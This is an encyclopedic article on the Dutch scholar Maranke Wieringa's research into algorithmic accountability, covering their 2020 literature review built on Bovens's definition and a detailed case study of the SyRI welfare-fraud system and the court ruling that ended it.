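# Maranke Wieringa: career and research on algorithmic accountability in Dutch government

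## From media studies to algorithms in government

Maranke Wieringa (born 1992) is a Dutch media and data scholar who studies how public bodies, especially Dutch municipalities, answer for the algorithms they use. Many readers discover Wieringa's work through a 2020 review of research on algorithmic accountability, which won a best student paper award at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Wieringa has since written about SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked personal data to flag possible welfare fraud, and about the people who work with data inside government. Wieringa began a PhD at Utrecht University in 2018. In 2022 they left their job there for consultancy and continued the PhD as an external candidate, without a university post.

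Algorithmic accountability is the obligation to explain and justify an algorithmic system to others who can question and judge it. Such a system includes both the software that calculates or selects and the people, rules and organisation that put it to use. Suppose two towns buy the same program for scoring benefit claims. In one town a high score prompts a clerk to phone the claimant, and in the other it stops the payment. Claimants in the two towns would want quite different things explained, even though the software is the same. Wieringa (2025) argues in *Municipalities Enacting Algorithms* that the legal, ethical and social implications of a system can shift completely when a different organisation adopts a technically identical one.

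### Education and first posts

Most of what Wieringa has published about their own path comes from *Responsible data science is a responsibility for all* (Fest, Wieringa and Wagner, 2022), an interview in the data science journal *Patterns* about the three researchers' backgrounds and a study they had just finished together. Wieringa briefly studied cabaret, then cultural and social development, and then took a bachelor's degree in cultural studies and a research master's in media studies. They then worked as a researcher at Utrecht Data School and taught at both Utrecht University and the University of Applied Sciences Utrecht. The interview gives no years for any of this before 2018.

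The master's programme was rather theoretical, and Wieringa recalled becoming "very disillusioned" with it. They thought "theory is only interesting when I can use it in practice", a preference that in their experience a humanities faculty does not always appreciate. Utrecht Data School offered research that was practical and still hard, and Wieringa credited it with changing their mind about academic work.

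Utrecht University describes the school as a platform for research and teaching. Its researchers study datafication, the spread of data collection and analysis into areas of life that used to do without them, in public management, policing and the media industry. They also teach digital methods and data visualisation. Mirko Tobias Schäfer, a media scholar at Utrecht, led the project. Most of its money came from what the university calls entrepreneurial research, in which outside organisations commission a study and the researchers use it to observe closely how those organisations handle data. This gives the researchers access that an academic with a questionnaire would struggle to get, but it also gives paying partners some influence over which questions the school takes up.

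Wieringa also belonged to the Datafied Society, a research platform at the same university with its own series of working papers. Much of Wieringa's early writing came out of these two groups, and Schäfer, the media scholar Karin van Es, and Daniela van Geenen of the University of Applied Sciences Utrecht were regular co-authors.

Before turning to government, Wieringa worked in software studies, a field whose scholars examine programs as cultural objects. Utrecht University lists two essays from 2016, one on amateurs who program Photoshop's "actions" and one on the *Portal* videogames and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, and a 2017 article on the signs in Photoshop's interface. By 2019 the list includes a piece for a general audience, written with G. van Schie and M. van de Vinne, whose Dutch title calls for a debate on SyRI that goes beyond privacy.

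### Political communities on Dutch Twitter

Between those dates Wieringa worked on politics and social media. *Political topic-communities and their framing practices in the Dutch Twittersphere* (Wieringa, van Geenen and colleagues, 2018) examines how politically interested users pick and present news. After Brexit and Donald Trump's election, politicians and journalists had been blaming social media for misinformation and manipulated audiences. The four researchers objected that such explanations attribute everything to the technology and ignore what users do with it.

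They collected more than 7.6 million Dutch tweets from 4 to 18 September 2016, having tried to choose a period without big events. The team built its map from the nearly 2.2 million that were retweets. Earlier research had found that people often retweet to show approval, so a chain of retweets is a fair sign of like-mindedness. Each account became a point in a network and each retweet a line between two points. The team then used the Louvain method, a standard procedure, to search for groups whose members retweeted one another more than they retweeted outsiders.

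The team described each group with a few measures. They used "modularity" to mean the share of a group's retweet links that stay inside the group. Density is the share of possible links within the group that exist. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, scores each account by how central it is.

Two groups stood out as political. One had about 40,000 accounts, leaned centre-left and was very mixed. The other had about 10,000 accounts, sympathised with the right or far right, and was much more tightly connected around a few central accounts. The larger group shared almost 387,000 links to media articles, or roughly ten per account, and the smaller one shared 345,785, or roughly thirty-five per account.

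Counting links cannot show whether somebody shares an article to recommend it or to mock it, so the researchers also read tweets. They drew 500 from each group and another 500 from the whole network as a baseline, giving central accounts a better chance of selection. They sorted the tweets using a scheme derived from the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who in 1973 distinguished audiences that accept a message, negotiate with it or oppose it. Wieringa had adapted the scheme for social media in 2017 by adding a framer between the medium and the audience, the user who posts the link with a comment of their own.

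In most tweets the framer agreed with the article. Users on the right shared a far higher percentage of alternative media, such as populist blogs, than users on the centre-left. They also linked heavily to mainstream outlets with a left-wing reputation, but tended to reframe those articles to fit the group's position. Wieringa and colleagues concluded that members of an echo chamber can draw on a wide range of sources, including opposing media, and cherry-pick and reframe what they find. They called this "willful" and compared it to pillarisation, the old division of Dutch society into religious and political blocs with their own newspapers and broadcasters.

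The finding about left-wing outlets is the most interesting, since it goes against the picture of users who never see the other side. Some of the other findings are weaker. Grouping accounts by approving retweets more or less guarantees like-minded groups. The two readers knew the coding scheme well but did not code the same tweets independently, so their rate of agreement is unknown. The team presented the reading as exploratory. "Willful" is also an inference, because tweets show what people posted but much less about what Twitter had shown them beforehand.

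### Tool criticism

A network map like the one in the Twitter study depends on dozens of choices that readers never see. Wieringa's other main line of early work addressed this problem. In *Tool criticism*, Van Es, Wieringa and Schäfer (2018) proposed that term for "the critical inquiry of knowledge technologies used for research purposes". In practice, researchers ask how a program's workings, interface and built-in assumptions affect the research process and findings.

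They took an example from the visual theorist Johanna Drucker about Google's Ngram tool, which charts how often a word occurs in the company's collection of scanned books. A rise in the chart for "god" shows only that the word became statistically more frequent in that collection, as indexed by Google's software. People conclude that the word was popular in a certain period, which is an easy mistake to make because the chart looks like a direct record of popularity.

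Their own case was Gephi, a free program for drawing network diagrams. People can use it to produce impressive diagrams without understanding the underlying statistics. In 2018 it also had no undo button and kept no record of what the user had done, so researchers could not retrace their steps and nobody else could check or repeat the work. Members of the Datafied Society, with the Digital Humanities Lab Utrecht, were therefore developing a "field notes" plugin that automatically logs selected choices and settings alongside the finished diagram.

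Wieringa was first author of the chapter on the plugin, whose title refers to making network visualisation in Gephi "accountable". The word only partly fits, because a log shows which settings a researcher chose but not why, or whether the choice was a good one. Somebody still has to explain that to critics. Van Es and colleagues saw a related problem with their own label, which they called somewhat misleading because it directs attention to the tool, when findings take shape in the interaction between the tool and the researcher.

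Wieringa and van Geenen also wrote a "biography" of a network graph, published in 2020. The method comes from the anthropologist Igor Kopytoff, who proposed following an object through its life as one would follow a person. For a graph, this means identifying when it changes the course of the research and examining how different audiences can or cannot engage with it. Wieringa later used Kopytoff's idea to trace the life of SyRI.

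In 2021, van Es, Schäfer and Wieringa returned to the subject of their working paper in *Tool Criticism and the Computational Turn*. They wrote that scholars trained in interpretation often treat their tools as neutral and objective once they turn to empirical research. The term "tool criticism" has seen some further use among humanities scholars, for instance in *Unpacking tool criticism as practice, in practice*, an article about people who analyse large datasets without being able to program.

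One piece of evidence that this carried over into the work on government is Internet Policy Review's author page, *Maranke Wieringa*, which dates from Wieringa's time as a lecturer. It gives the focus of their research as "(scholarly and municipal) accountability in data projects", which treats the researcher who must explain a graph and the town that must explain an algorithm as two cases of one problem. Both bodies of work also look at software and its users together. In the Twitter study, the user is a framer who stands between article and audience, and in the later studies, the user is a municipality that decides what a program is for.

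Leaving out the settings of a diagram is poor scholarly practice, and the usual remedy is to document them. Better records also help when a government system flags a resident for fraud, but somebody needs the authority to ask for them. The resident may not know that the system exists and has far less power to demand an explanation.

### The PhD plan and the toolkit

Wieringa became a PhD student in Utrecht University's department of Media and Culture Studies in September 2018, with a project titled "Approaching Algorithmic Account(-)Ability". Data School's *Welcoming our 2 new PhDs!* gives its three-part research question: how municipalities currently see algorithmic accountability, whether and how they practise it, and how they could do it better.

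For the first part of the project, Wieringa planned a national overview with VNG Realisatie, which belongs to the Association of Netherlands Municipalities and helps its members carry out joint plans. Wieringa also planned to study one case, a fraud detection system that several municipalities were using to screen people on benefits and that members of parliament had recently discussed. Data School did not name the system in its announcement, so it may not have been SyRI, the case on which Wieringa eventually published.

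The second part was a toolkit that Wieringa would develop with data professionals in municipalities, including decision-makers and data scientists. It was meant to get them to reflect on how an algorithm reaches its results, make that reflection a formal step in municipal projects, and give them a sound way to account for how the algorithm works and which public values went into it. The plan tied this to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which had begun to apply a few months earlier.

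The toolkit was also a research method. Building it would give Wieringa "a seat at the table" from which to observe what data professionals thought about accountability and what they did about it, and those observations would inform the national overview. This approach applied the Data School's way of working to a thesis. A drawback is that a researcher who advises people on how to account for their algorithms is then partly studying the results of that advice.

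It is unclear whether the toolkit was ever finished. It does not appear in Utrecht University's list of Wieringa's publications from 2016 to 2023, or among the works on their university profile as of May 2026. Such lists favour articles and chapters, so they could omit a tool that went straight to municipalities. The other parts of the plan are better documented. Wieringa's article on SyRI came out in January 2023, and the 2025 chapter on municipalities draws on field notes, interviews, documents and four years of engagement with the people who do this work. The chapter comes close to the overview promised in the plan, though its abstract does not mention VNG Realisatie.

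### Consultancy and the external PhD

Wieringa wrote in the interview with Fest and colleagues that they stopped working for the university in 2022 because of "institutional ableism", or discrimination against disabled people by an institution. By October of that year they were a consultant at Parell Group, a firm in Arnhem, where they advised on data-driven work and the use of algorithms in government. Wieringa said they were happy combining the job with their thesis, which dealt with much the same subject, although consultancy left less room for research.

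Their co-author Ben Wagner, then at Delft University of Technology, regretted the move. He had sought Wieringa out because he admired their conference work, and he hoped for a world in which they could still choose a full-time academic career. Wagner also praised the PhD supervisors at Utrecht for supporting the joint project but did not name them. Wieringa thanks two Utrecht professors, José van Dijck and Albert Meijer, in the article on SyRI, but this does not establish who supervised the thesis.

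The most recent dated record of Wieringa's employer is from 10 January 2023, when *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (Wieringa, 2023) listed affiliations with Utrecht University's Governing the Digital Society and Parell Datavision in Arnhem. Utrecht University still had a profile page for Wieringa in May 2026, but that does not prove that the university employs them. The newest work on the page was the chapter of March 2025, and no doctoral thesis was listed.

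## The 2020 review of research on algorithmic accountability

By the late 2010s, many people were calling for algorithmic accountability. New York City had set up a task force on automated decisions, and the Dutch government had included "open algorithms" in its plan for open government. In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) objected that nobody had properly defined the term. Lawyers, computer scientists and media scholars were working on much the same problem under different names, and few of them used the theory of accountability that scholars of government had already developed. Wieringa wrote the review while doing a PhD, to connect this research with that theory and arrive at a definition.

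### Searching for a subject without a settled name

In a systematic review, researchers follow explicit rules for finding and selecting studies, so that others can check or repeat the search. Wieringa used PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), a reporting standard from medicine. Systematic reviews normally cover a narrow topic and studies that share a method and produce comparable numbers. Algorithmic accountability is a broad topic, and studies of it seldom share a method or produce comparable numbers.

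Vocabulary was the biggest obstacle. Wieringa (2019), in *Doing a systematic review/meta analysis on fuzzy phenomena*, a post for Utrecht Data School, gave the example of somebody who searches for "World War I" and misses the material from the time, when people called it the Great War. In the same way, an article about ethics and AI may be about accountability without using the word. Wieringa therefore took the search terms from the literature itself, in two rounds:

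1. Wieringa started with 27 articles they already knew to be relevant and collected the keywords that the articles' authors had chosen. Merging near-duplicates left 79.
2. They used Gephi to map which keywords appeared together, and built a first query from the strongest combinations.
3. They ran it in Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and screened 2,076 English results from 2008 to 2018 by title and, if in doubt, by abstract. Of these, 114 were clearly relevant.
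4. They mapped the keywords of the relevant articles and wrote the final query. This second round was meant to correct any bias in the original 27.
5. On 8 November 2018 they ran the final query in Web of Science and in Scopus, a similar database. It returned 5,618 titles from the first and 16,188 from the second, after the removal of duplicates within Scopus. Screening, merging and a last round of exclusions left 242 articles.

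The thematic analysis covers 61 articles, although people usually cite the figure of 242. Wieringa selected 93 "core articles" based on their titles and abstracts, then dropped about a third after closer reading, mostly because they were opinion pieces or other texts that did not report original research. Wieringa called the results preliminary.

The post openly describes the method's weaknesses. Wieringa discarded 96 to 98 percent of the final query's results, so the selection depended heavily on one researcher's judgement of relevance. Legal scholars attach keywords to their articles less often, so they had less influence on the query. Wieringa checked the query against the original 27 articles and found that it would retrieve 24 of them once the databases had been updated. This was a lenient test, since those articles had supplied the first set of keywords. The review also excludes books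 and everything not in English, and Wieringa acknowledged that it may favour the way people in richer countries discuss the subject.

The review's documentation is unusually thorough, which fits Wieringa's earlier work on tool criticism. Wieringa joked about trying to "algorithmically account for my literature review on algorithmic accountability". A footnote lists Gephi's layout settings and the iteration at which the program stopped (125,551).

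### Bovens's definition and its five parts

Wieringa organised the articles using a definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which the governance scholar Mark Bovens asked how anyone could establish that the European Union lacked accountability. Bovens defined accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Wieringa divided this into five parts: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the account and the consequences.

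**Actor.** Many people contribute to an algorithmic system, so it is often hard to say who should explain it. Wieringa distinguished decision-makers, who determine what the system should do, from developers and users. A forum may call on an individual, a manager who answers for a department, or the organisation as a legal entity. Who is responsible also depends on what went wrong, since the person responsible for a malfunction may have nothing to do with the harm a system causes when it works as designed.

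Outside suppliers add to the difficulty. Wieringa described a Dutch municipality of about 100,000 people that was testing a company's software for detecting benefit fraud. The staff did not know how the software weighted its inputs, and an investigator told Wieringa that they knew the system worked but had no idea why. The staff felt they could not take full responsibility for the software, so they treated its results like anonymous tips.

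An account is of little use to its forum, the people who receive it, if they cannot understand or challenge it. Bovens sorted forums into five types, from political bodies to society at large, and Wieringa stressed that they need different explanations. Judges, for instance, may lack the technical expertise they need, and engineers may not know the law that applies to their own system.

The **relationship** between actor and forum has three phases. The actor gives information, the forum discusses it and asks questions, and the forum may then impose consequences. Each phase can be strong or weak regardless of the others. For example, a city could send its council extensive information that nobody debates. Wieringa also wanted the parties to be clear about their purpose, which may be democratic control over officials, protection against abuse of power, or feedback that helps an organisation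 improve. An inquiry that suits one purpose may be inadequate for another.

**Account.** Wieringa arranged the questions for this part around the stages through which developers take a piece of software:

- *Ex ante* ("before the event") covers planning and analysis. Who is making the system, and whose values inform it? What should it do, why is it needed, and which alternatives did the organisation reject? Whom will it affect?
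- *In medias res* ("in the middle of things") covers design, programming and testing. How does the system work, and how accurate and fair is it? How much freedom does the user have to depart from its result? The "middle" in this scheme is mainly the making of the system, which is easy to misread as its daily use.
- *Ex post* ("after the event") covers maintenance and evaluation once the system is running. Does it still match its specifications and the values behind it? What can the organisation tell someone about how a decision came about?

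The boundaries between stages are loose, because a failed test can send developers back to planning. Two of Wieringa's examples show why a single account at the start would not be enough. In Rotterdam, a program ended people's repayment arrangements if an instalment was one cent off. A coalition that included left-leaning parties replaced the city's centre-right one in 2018, but software keeps applying its existing rules after an election until someone revises them.

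The other example is a large municipality whose supplier was training software to remove personal details from permits before publication. Officials were considering whether to drop the human check once the software reached 95 percent accuracy. Wieringa took this to mean the software would remove too much in 2.5 percent of cases and too little in another 2.5 percent. But the errors need not split evenly, and the split matters because removing too much makes a permit less useful, while removing too little exposes someone's private information. An official who justifies the system with the 95 percent figure alone has not explained which kind of mistake the municipality would accept.

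The consequences an actor can face depend on its relationship with the forum. In a vertical relationship the forum has formal power over the actor, as a court does, while in a horizontal one the actor's obligation is only moral. Auditors and ombudsmen often fall in between, which Bovens called diagonal accountability. Wieringa was wary of self-regulation and used the term "virtue-washing" for organisations that display good behaviour to protect their reputation or to escape a forum with real power. Wieringa's example of self-regulation was the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded in 2016. Wieringa found its aims commendable but saw a risk of virtue-washing in such initiatives.

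### The definition

Wieringa drew on this research to define algorithmic accountability as "a networked account for a socio-technical algorithmic system." The account covers the stages of the system's life.

"Networked" means that several actors may owe explanations to several forums, each for the part they controlled. An "account" includes a justification as well as a description, and the forum must be able to question it and pass judgement. "Socio-technical" means that the system includes people and working practices as well as software. The reference to stages means that a single report on launch day is not a complete account.

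Examining every algorithm in full would require too many resources, so Wieringa allowed for modular accounts of particular aspects of a system as well as integral accounts of the whole. Wieringa also suggested that organisations could start with systems that substantially affect individuals.

The review can help identify what is missing from an accountability arrangement. A council member could go through the five parts and find that nobody has named the responsible official, or that the supervisory board has no powers. The review is less useful for deciding how much explanation is enough, because Wieringa put each part on a scale and warned against both too little and too much, but gave no thresholds. Because it covers academic articles up to 2018, the review cannot establish how often governments account for their algorithms in this way or whether residents benefit when they do.

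### An invented example: the wrong parking fine

Suppose a city uses camera cars to read number plates and check them against a list of vehicles with paid parking. The software misreads one character on the plate of a car parked without payment, and the fine goes to a woman whose car never left her drive. A company supplied the software, the head of the parking department accepted its error rate, and a clerk is supposed to look at each photograph before the fine goes out.

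The city could respond to her complaint by publishing the code. With expert help, she might find the step that compares plates with the list. She would still not know why the city chose this system, who decided that its error rate was acceptable, or whether the clerk looked at the photograph. The code might not explain the misreading either, since that could depend on the images used to train the software. Nobody would be obliged to reply to her or cancel the fine.

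Wieringa's definition would require more of the city and its supplier. The head of parking would justify the choice of cameras and the errors the city expected (ex ante). The company would explain how it tested the software on dirty or damaged plates, and the department would explain how much time it planned to give clerks for each photograph (in medias res). The city would then track how many fines it had to withdraw and change the system if there were too many (ex post). The woman could take her fine to a judge, who could annul it, and the city council could question the policy and order the department to change it. Wieringa contrasted the passive offer of transparency, "see for yourself how it works", with the active stance of accountability, "let me tell you how it works, and why".

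Canada's public register of government AI systems falls short in this way. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) argues that the register nominally makes human decision-makers responsible while obscuring how automation shapes their decisions. In the parking example, the equivalent would be an entry that names the clerk as the decision-maker but omits that the clerk has three seconds per photograph.

### Reception and criticism

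The programme of the Barcelona conference lists Wieringa's review first in its opening session on accountability (FAccT, 2020). The review won the student paper award in a track that included the social sciences, humanities and law. A separate student award went to a computer science paper on explaining retail forecasts.

Other researchers soon put the definition to practical use. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) were concerned about employees who remain responsible for decisions after their employer introduces software to guide those decisions. They adopted Wieringa's view that responsibility is spread over several actors who owe explanations inside and outside the organisation. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they then developed guidelines for employers and works councils, and a prototype digital tool called Vera. Organisations can use Vera to map who is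 responsible for what and to spot "responsibility vacuums", where nobody is responsible.

The computer scientists Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) criticized Wieringa's review in *Designing Accountable Systems* as an example of work that picks a definition of accountability and declares it typical. In their view, computer scientists should be able to build systems for any definition and leave the debate over definitions to social scientists.

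To compare definitions, they drew each one as a structural causal model, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The definitions by Bovens and the political scientist Staffan Lindberg produced the same diagram. In it, an agent's action affects a third party, perhaps through an intermediate step, and the third party can demand an explanation. RACI, a management method for dividing up roles in a team, produced a different diagram. It adds people whom the team consults and a person who instructs the agent, but it has no outside party comparable to a forum.

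The shared diagram makes Wieringa's choice of Bovens look less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that Bovens and Lindberg differ on sanctions. Bovens's wording covers punishing someone either for refusing to explain or for what they did, while Lindberg's definition includes only the first. Under Lindberg's definition, a council that disciplines the parking department for refusing to explain a wrong fine is holding it accountable, but penalizing the department for the fine itself is not part of accountability.

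Wieringa turned to Bovens's theory to "avoid reinventing the wheel". Lindberg has also directly criticized the vocabulary of "an actor and a forum" as "reinventing the wheel". He says it gives old ideas new names and blurs the line between accountability and other limits on power.

Kacianka and Pretschner add a formal way to rule actors out. They applied their method to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, and compared three possible designs for such a car. In one design, the safety driver has no influence on the car's path, so the diagram has no arrow from driver to collision and the driver cannot be accountable for it. By the same check, the parking clerk would not be accountable if the software sent out fines before anyone could stop them. Wieringa asked how much control users have, but did not offer a procedure for using the answer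 to rule anyone out.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, raised the different problem of who holds the forum to account. A regulator that depends on developers for its information may gradually come to share their views. The paper therefore proposed adding the affected public as a third party that can challenge the forum, mainly through the courts, as in American environmental law. Under that law, a developer whose project needs federal approval has to document its likely environmental effects, and residents who consider the assessment inadequate can sue the agency that accepted it. This is often easier than suing the developer, because residents do not have to prove such direct harm.

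Wieringa's framework allows for citizens as a forum, but it does not require that they be able to challenge other forums, which seems to be a gap. If a regulator had approved the parking cameras based on the city's own error figures, the fined woman could contest her fine but not the approval.

Outside research cannot fully make up for this. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, found 62 studies in which researchers audited algorithms, and reported that such audits had exposed problematic behaviour in systems used by the public. Metcalf and colleagues noted that even after audits that made headlines, change depended on companies acting voluntarily. They wanted the public to have a legal right to see assessments, and researchers to have access too. Their argument relies mostly on American cases, and the obstacles to going to court differ elsewhere.

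In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues examined what happens inside organisations that have to produce accounts. They started from Bovens's model and cited Wieringa on the use of records for scrutiny. They surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87 percent worked for organisations that automatically recorded information about their systems, and 58 percent agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, nearly always for the better.

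However, 23 respondents reported that employees had resisted or evaded the record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The percentages are rough because the survey relies on what an online sample chose to report. Even so, the answers show that some employees, knowing that a forum may read their records, write them accordingly, a problem the 2020 review hardly discusses. In the invented city, if clerks had to tick a box for every photograph they checked, the city would get a complete set of ticks whether or not anyone had looked at the photographs.

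## The SyRI welfare-fraud system as a test of accountability

Wieringa's 2020 literature review set out what an account of an algorithm should contain, but it could not show whether anyone manages to get one. For a 2023 article in *Data & Policy*, Wieringa therefore studied everyone who had tried to hold the government to account for a single Dutch system, SyRI. The aim was to find out how far familiar forms of accountability still work for algorithmic systems, and what new questions such systems raise.

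### What SyRI did, and where

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) was an initiative of the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, and municipalities could apply to use it in a particular neighbourhood. It linked records that different public bodies held on residents, checked them for discrepancies and produced a shortlist of people to investigate. For example, a person might claim a benefit for living alone at an address where other records place two adults. Wieringa describes SyRI as a tool against welfare fraud, but it also covered tax fraud, according to The Hague District Court's summary of the judgment that ended its use, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.

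A government decree of September 2014 let SyRI draw on 16 kinds of data: employment, penalties and sentences, taxes, property, refusals of benefits, residence, identity, civic integration, compliance with the law, education, pensions, return-to-work programmes, debts, benefits, permits and health insurance. The State described the software as "a simple decision tree", which sorts cases through a series of questions. But the legislation allowed other techniques, and outsiders could not establish which one the government used.

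Four municipalities ran five SyRI projects, all in what the State called "problem neighbourhoods", areas with a lot of poverty, crime and unemployment. The software's design did not require this focus, which Wieringa suggests may have come from the neighbourhood programme to which SyRI belonged.

| Municipality | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven | 2015 | The team largely worked around SyRI in half of the investigation, because of trouble with the data, and did not use it in the other half |
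| Rotterdam (first project) | 2016 | The city stopped after a month for lack of capacity |
| Capelle aan den IJssel | April 2016 | SyRI yielded no insights beyond those from other methods, and nobody pursued its leads |
| Haarlem | Early 2018 | The city stopped in 2019, citing lack of time |
| Rotterdam (Bloemhof and Hillesluis) | Early 2018 | The mayor ended the project in July 2019, after protests |

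The outcomes for Eindhoven and Capelle come from the projects' own 2018 final reports. Amnesty International's *Je moet soms flink tegen de wet aan duwen*, an interview with the writer Maxim Februari, gives a conflicting figure for Capelle. It cites the ministry as telling the website AlgorithmWatch that 62 of the 113 people SyRI flagged there turned out not to have committed fraud. If nobody pursued the leads, it is unclear how the ministry knew this, unless investigators had checked the same people for other reasons. The figure also does not show that the other 51 had committed fraud. In June 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not detected a single case of fraud.

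### Scavenging for evidence

SyRI was secret by design and the subject of a lawsuit during Wieringa's research, so they could not expect to observe the ministry from inside. Instead they used scavenging, a method of gathering evidence on a closed subject from whatever documents, events and reports a researcher can reach. Ethnographers had used it to study secluded groups such as nuclear physicists.

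Wieringa collected 146 items, mostly documents from a freedom of information request (65) and media coverage (43). The rest were 14 political documents, eight reports from regulators, six government announcements, five items from the court case and notes on five seminars and similar events. Wieringa used these to build a timeline and write a "biography" of SyRI, using a method they had earlier applied to a network graph. They then sorted each episode by who asked for an explanation, who was asked, and what power the asker had to insist on one.

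This approach works well for studying accountability, because much of it is publicly documented in parliamentary records, court judgments and regulators' advice. It works much less well for studying what happened inside the projects. Wieringa attended the court hearing but reconstructed many other episodes from later reports. Wieringa had only anecdotal material on the social media discussion and left it out. The inventory lists no interviews with the officials who ran SyRI or the residents it flagged, and at the seminars Wieringa often heard the system's opponents. The article is therefore better evidence of how critics and institutions dealt with SyRI than of what it was like to work with the system or be flagged by it.

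### The institutional phase

Wieringa divides the case into two phases. In the institutional phase, from about 2012 to 2016, scrutiny took place almost entirely within official bodies. Much of it was open to the public, but hardly anyone paid attention.

The Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, were the first bodies to object. They provided **administrative accountability**, in which independent supervisors check the government but have little formal power over it. The Data Protection Authority had already criticised SyRI's two predecessors, Waterproof (2004–2007) for failing to anonymise data and Black Box (2008–2014) for having no legal basis. The government redeveloped the system partly in response, and in 2012 it proposed legislation to give the system a legal basis.

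The Data Protection Authority and the Council of State both advised against the proposal. The Authority thought that the intrusion was out of proportion to the benefit, that the government had not shown it was choosing the least intrusive method, and that the proposal defined too loosely what officials could use the data for. It also wanted the government to inform people who ended up on the list. The Council of State found the proposal not specific enough.

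**Political accountability** is owed to elected bodies, here the House of Representatives and the Senate. Unlike the regulators, they could have stopped SyRI. Both passed the bill without debate, the House in September 2013 and the Senate on 1 October. The Dutch call such a bill a *hamerstuk* ("hammer piece") because the chair only has to bring down the gavel.

Wieringa writes that the Data Protection Authority had criticised the legislation twice by the time it passed. The documents cited in the article's footnotes suggest otherwise, since the second opinion concerned the draft decree and dates from February 2014, after both votes. This makes little difference to the argument, because members of parliament could already read the two negative opinions of 2012.

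Wieringa thinks nobody asked for a debate because politicians saw SyRI as an administrative tool that would make existing work more efficient, not as a political matter. Wieringa leaves open whether members of parliament lacked the knowledge to see the risks, missed the warnings or found the need for SyRI self-evident. The article also states that politicians later admitted they had been too passive, but it cites only one newspaper report, from October 2019. A speech by Kathalijne Buitenweg, a member of parliament for the green party GroenLinks, offers some support. Buitenweg (2021) recalled the Council of State's remark that it could hardly think of any personal data the proposal left out. She said parliament had still not discussed the proposal's limitless scope, because it all seemed so practical and logical and everyone wanted to fight fraud as hard as possible.

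### The public phase

The second phase began when a coalition of outsiders asked the ministry for documents. Its members were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the civil rights group Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, the foundations Privacy First and KDVP, the National Clients' Council, the trade union federation FNV and two writers. Their request was an example of **social accountability**, in which citizens and their organisations demand an explanation directly from the government.

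The article is inconsistent about the date of the request. In the chronology, the coalition "convened" at the end of 2016 to file it, but the analysis dates the request to 2017. Both would be true if the members came together in late 2016 and filed some weeks later, which would fit Wieringa's dating of the public phase from about 2017. The article doesn't give an exact day.

The request covered 113 documents. The ministry released 12 in full and 52 in part, sometimes with so much blacked out that little more than the title remained. It withheld the other 49, of which six were already public and 19 concerned a different topic. But the coalition did not get the audit reports and privacy assessments it needed to judge whether SyRI was proportionate. The government justified the secrecy by arguing that fraudsters could exploit knowledge of its methods. Wieringa objects that the government gave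 this concern so much weight that outsiders could hardly hold it to account.

A social forum has no formal power, so the coalition looked for forums that had it. In March 2018 it sued the State. One of its lawyers said the lawsuit was meant more to start a public debate than to get a verdict.

At the same time, the coalition sought media coverage. In **mediatized accountability**, the traditional media may report on other forums, prompt them to act, or judge the government themselves. Wieringa found examples of all three. Newspapers covered the lawsuit and the residents' protests in Rotterdam, *de Volkskrant* reported on SyRI's failure to find fraud, and an editorial in *NRC* called for SyRI to be suspended until there were better safeguards.

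The writers Maxim Februari and Tommy Wieringa were important to this plan. Tommy Wieringa is not Maranke Wieringa, who studied the lawsuit but was not a party to it. The coalition admitted that the two writers had little personal stake in the matter, but they could appear on prime-time television. Their small stake counted against them in court. The Correspondent's *How a small group of activists put Big Brother on trial* (2020) reported from the courtroom that the judge saw nothing to suggest a direct link between SyRI and their private lives. The court declared both writers and the National Clients' Council inadmissible as plaintiffs, according to *SyRI naar de prullenbak verwezen*, an account by the Piratenpartij, a political party whose members were present. The case went on with the remaining organisations.

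In June 2018 two members of parliament, Buitenweg and Kees Verhoeven of the liberal party D66, proposed a motion to make SyRI's data, algorithms and methods public. Wieringa writes that the State Secretary, Tamara van Ark, "denied" it, but Buitenweg's written questions from that October show that Van Ark opposed the motion and the two members postponed it. The Capelle report had prompted Buitenweg's questions, published by the Tweede Kamer (2018), the Dutch House of Representatives. She asked the government to record why and how each SyRI investigation took place and to log the input and output data, so that somebody could check afterwards whether the investigation had been justified.

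It is hard to say how much of this was due to the lawsuit. Privacy First, one of the plaintiffs, says the suit made several municipalities stop, including Rotterdam. Wieringa is more careful, and reports that people informally mentioned media and public pressure among the reasons for Rotterdam's decision. Haarlem's stated reason was lack of time.

### The judgment

In legal accountability, a court tests conduct against legal standards and can impose consequences. The Hague District Court heard the case on 29 October 2019. Days earlier, Philip Alston, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had sent the court a brief supporting much of the coalition's argument. He warned of threats to human rights, especially for the poorest, as the American Society of International Law noted in its comments on the case.

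The coalition relied on the European Convention on Human Rights because Dutch courts may not review acts of parliament against the Dutch constitution. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life. A government may interfere with private life for a legitimate purpose, but it must strike a fair balance between that purpose and the intrusion.

On 5 February 2020 the court found that SyRI intruded heavily on private life and that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose. It also agreed with the State that the government should use new technology for this. *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter*, a commentary by Çapkurt and Schuurmans, opens with this point. But because the effects of new technology can be hard to foresee, the court held that the State had a special responsibility to be careful, which the SyRI legislation did not meet. The rules did not disclose what kind of algorithm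 the risk model used, how the inspectorate analysed risks or how the model had been validated. Without this information, residents could not defend themselves against being flagged and the court could not check how the decision tree worked. The court therefore declared the SyRI rules non-binding. In April the government announced that it would not appeal.

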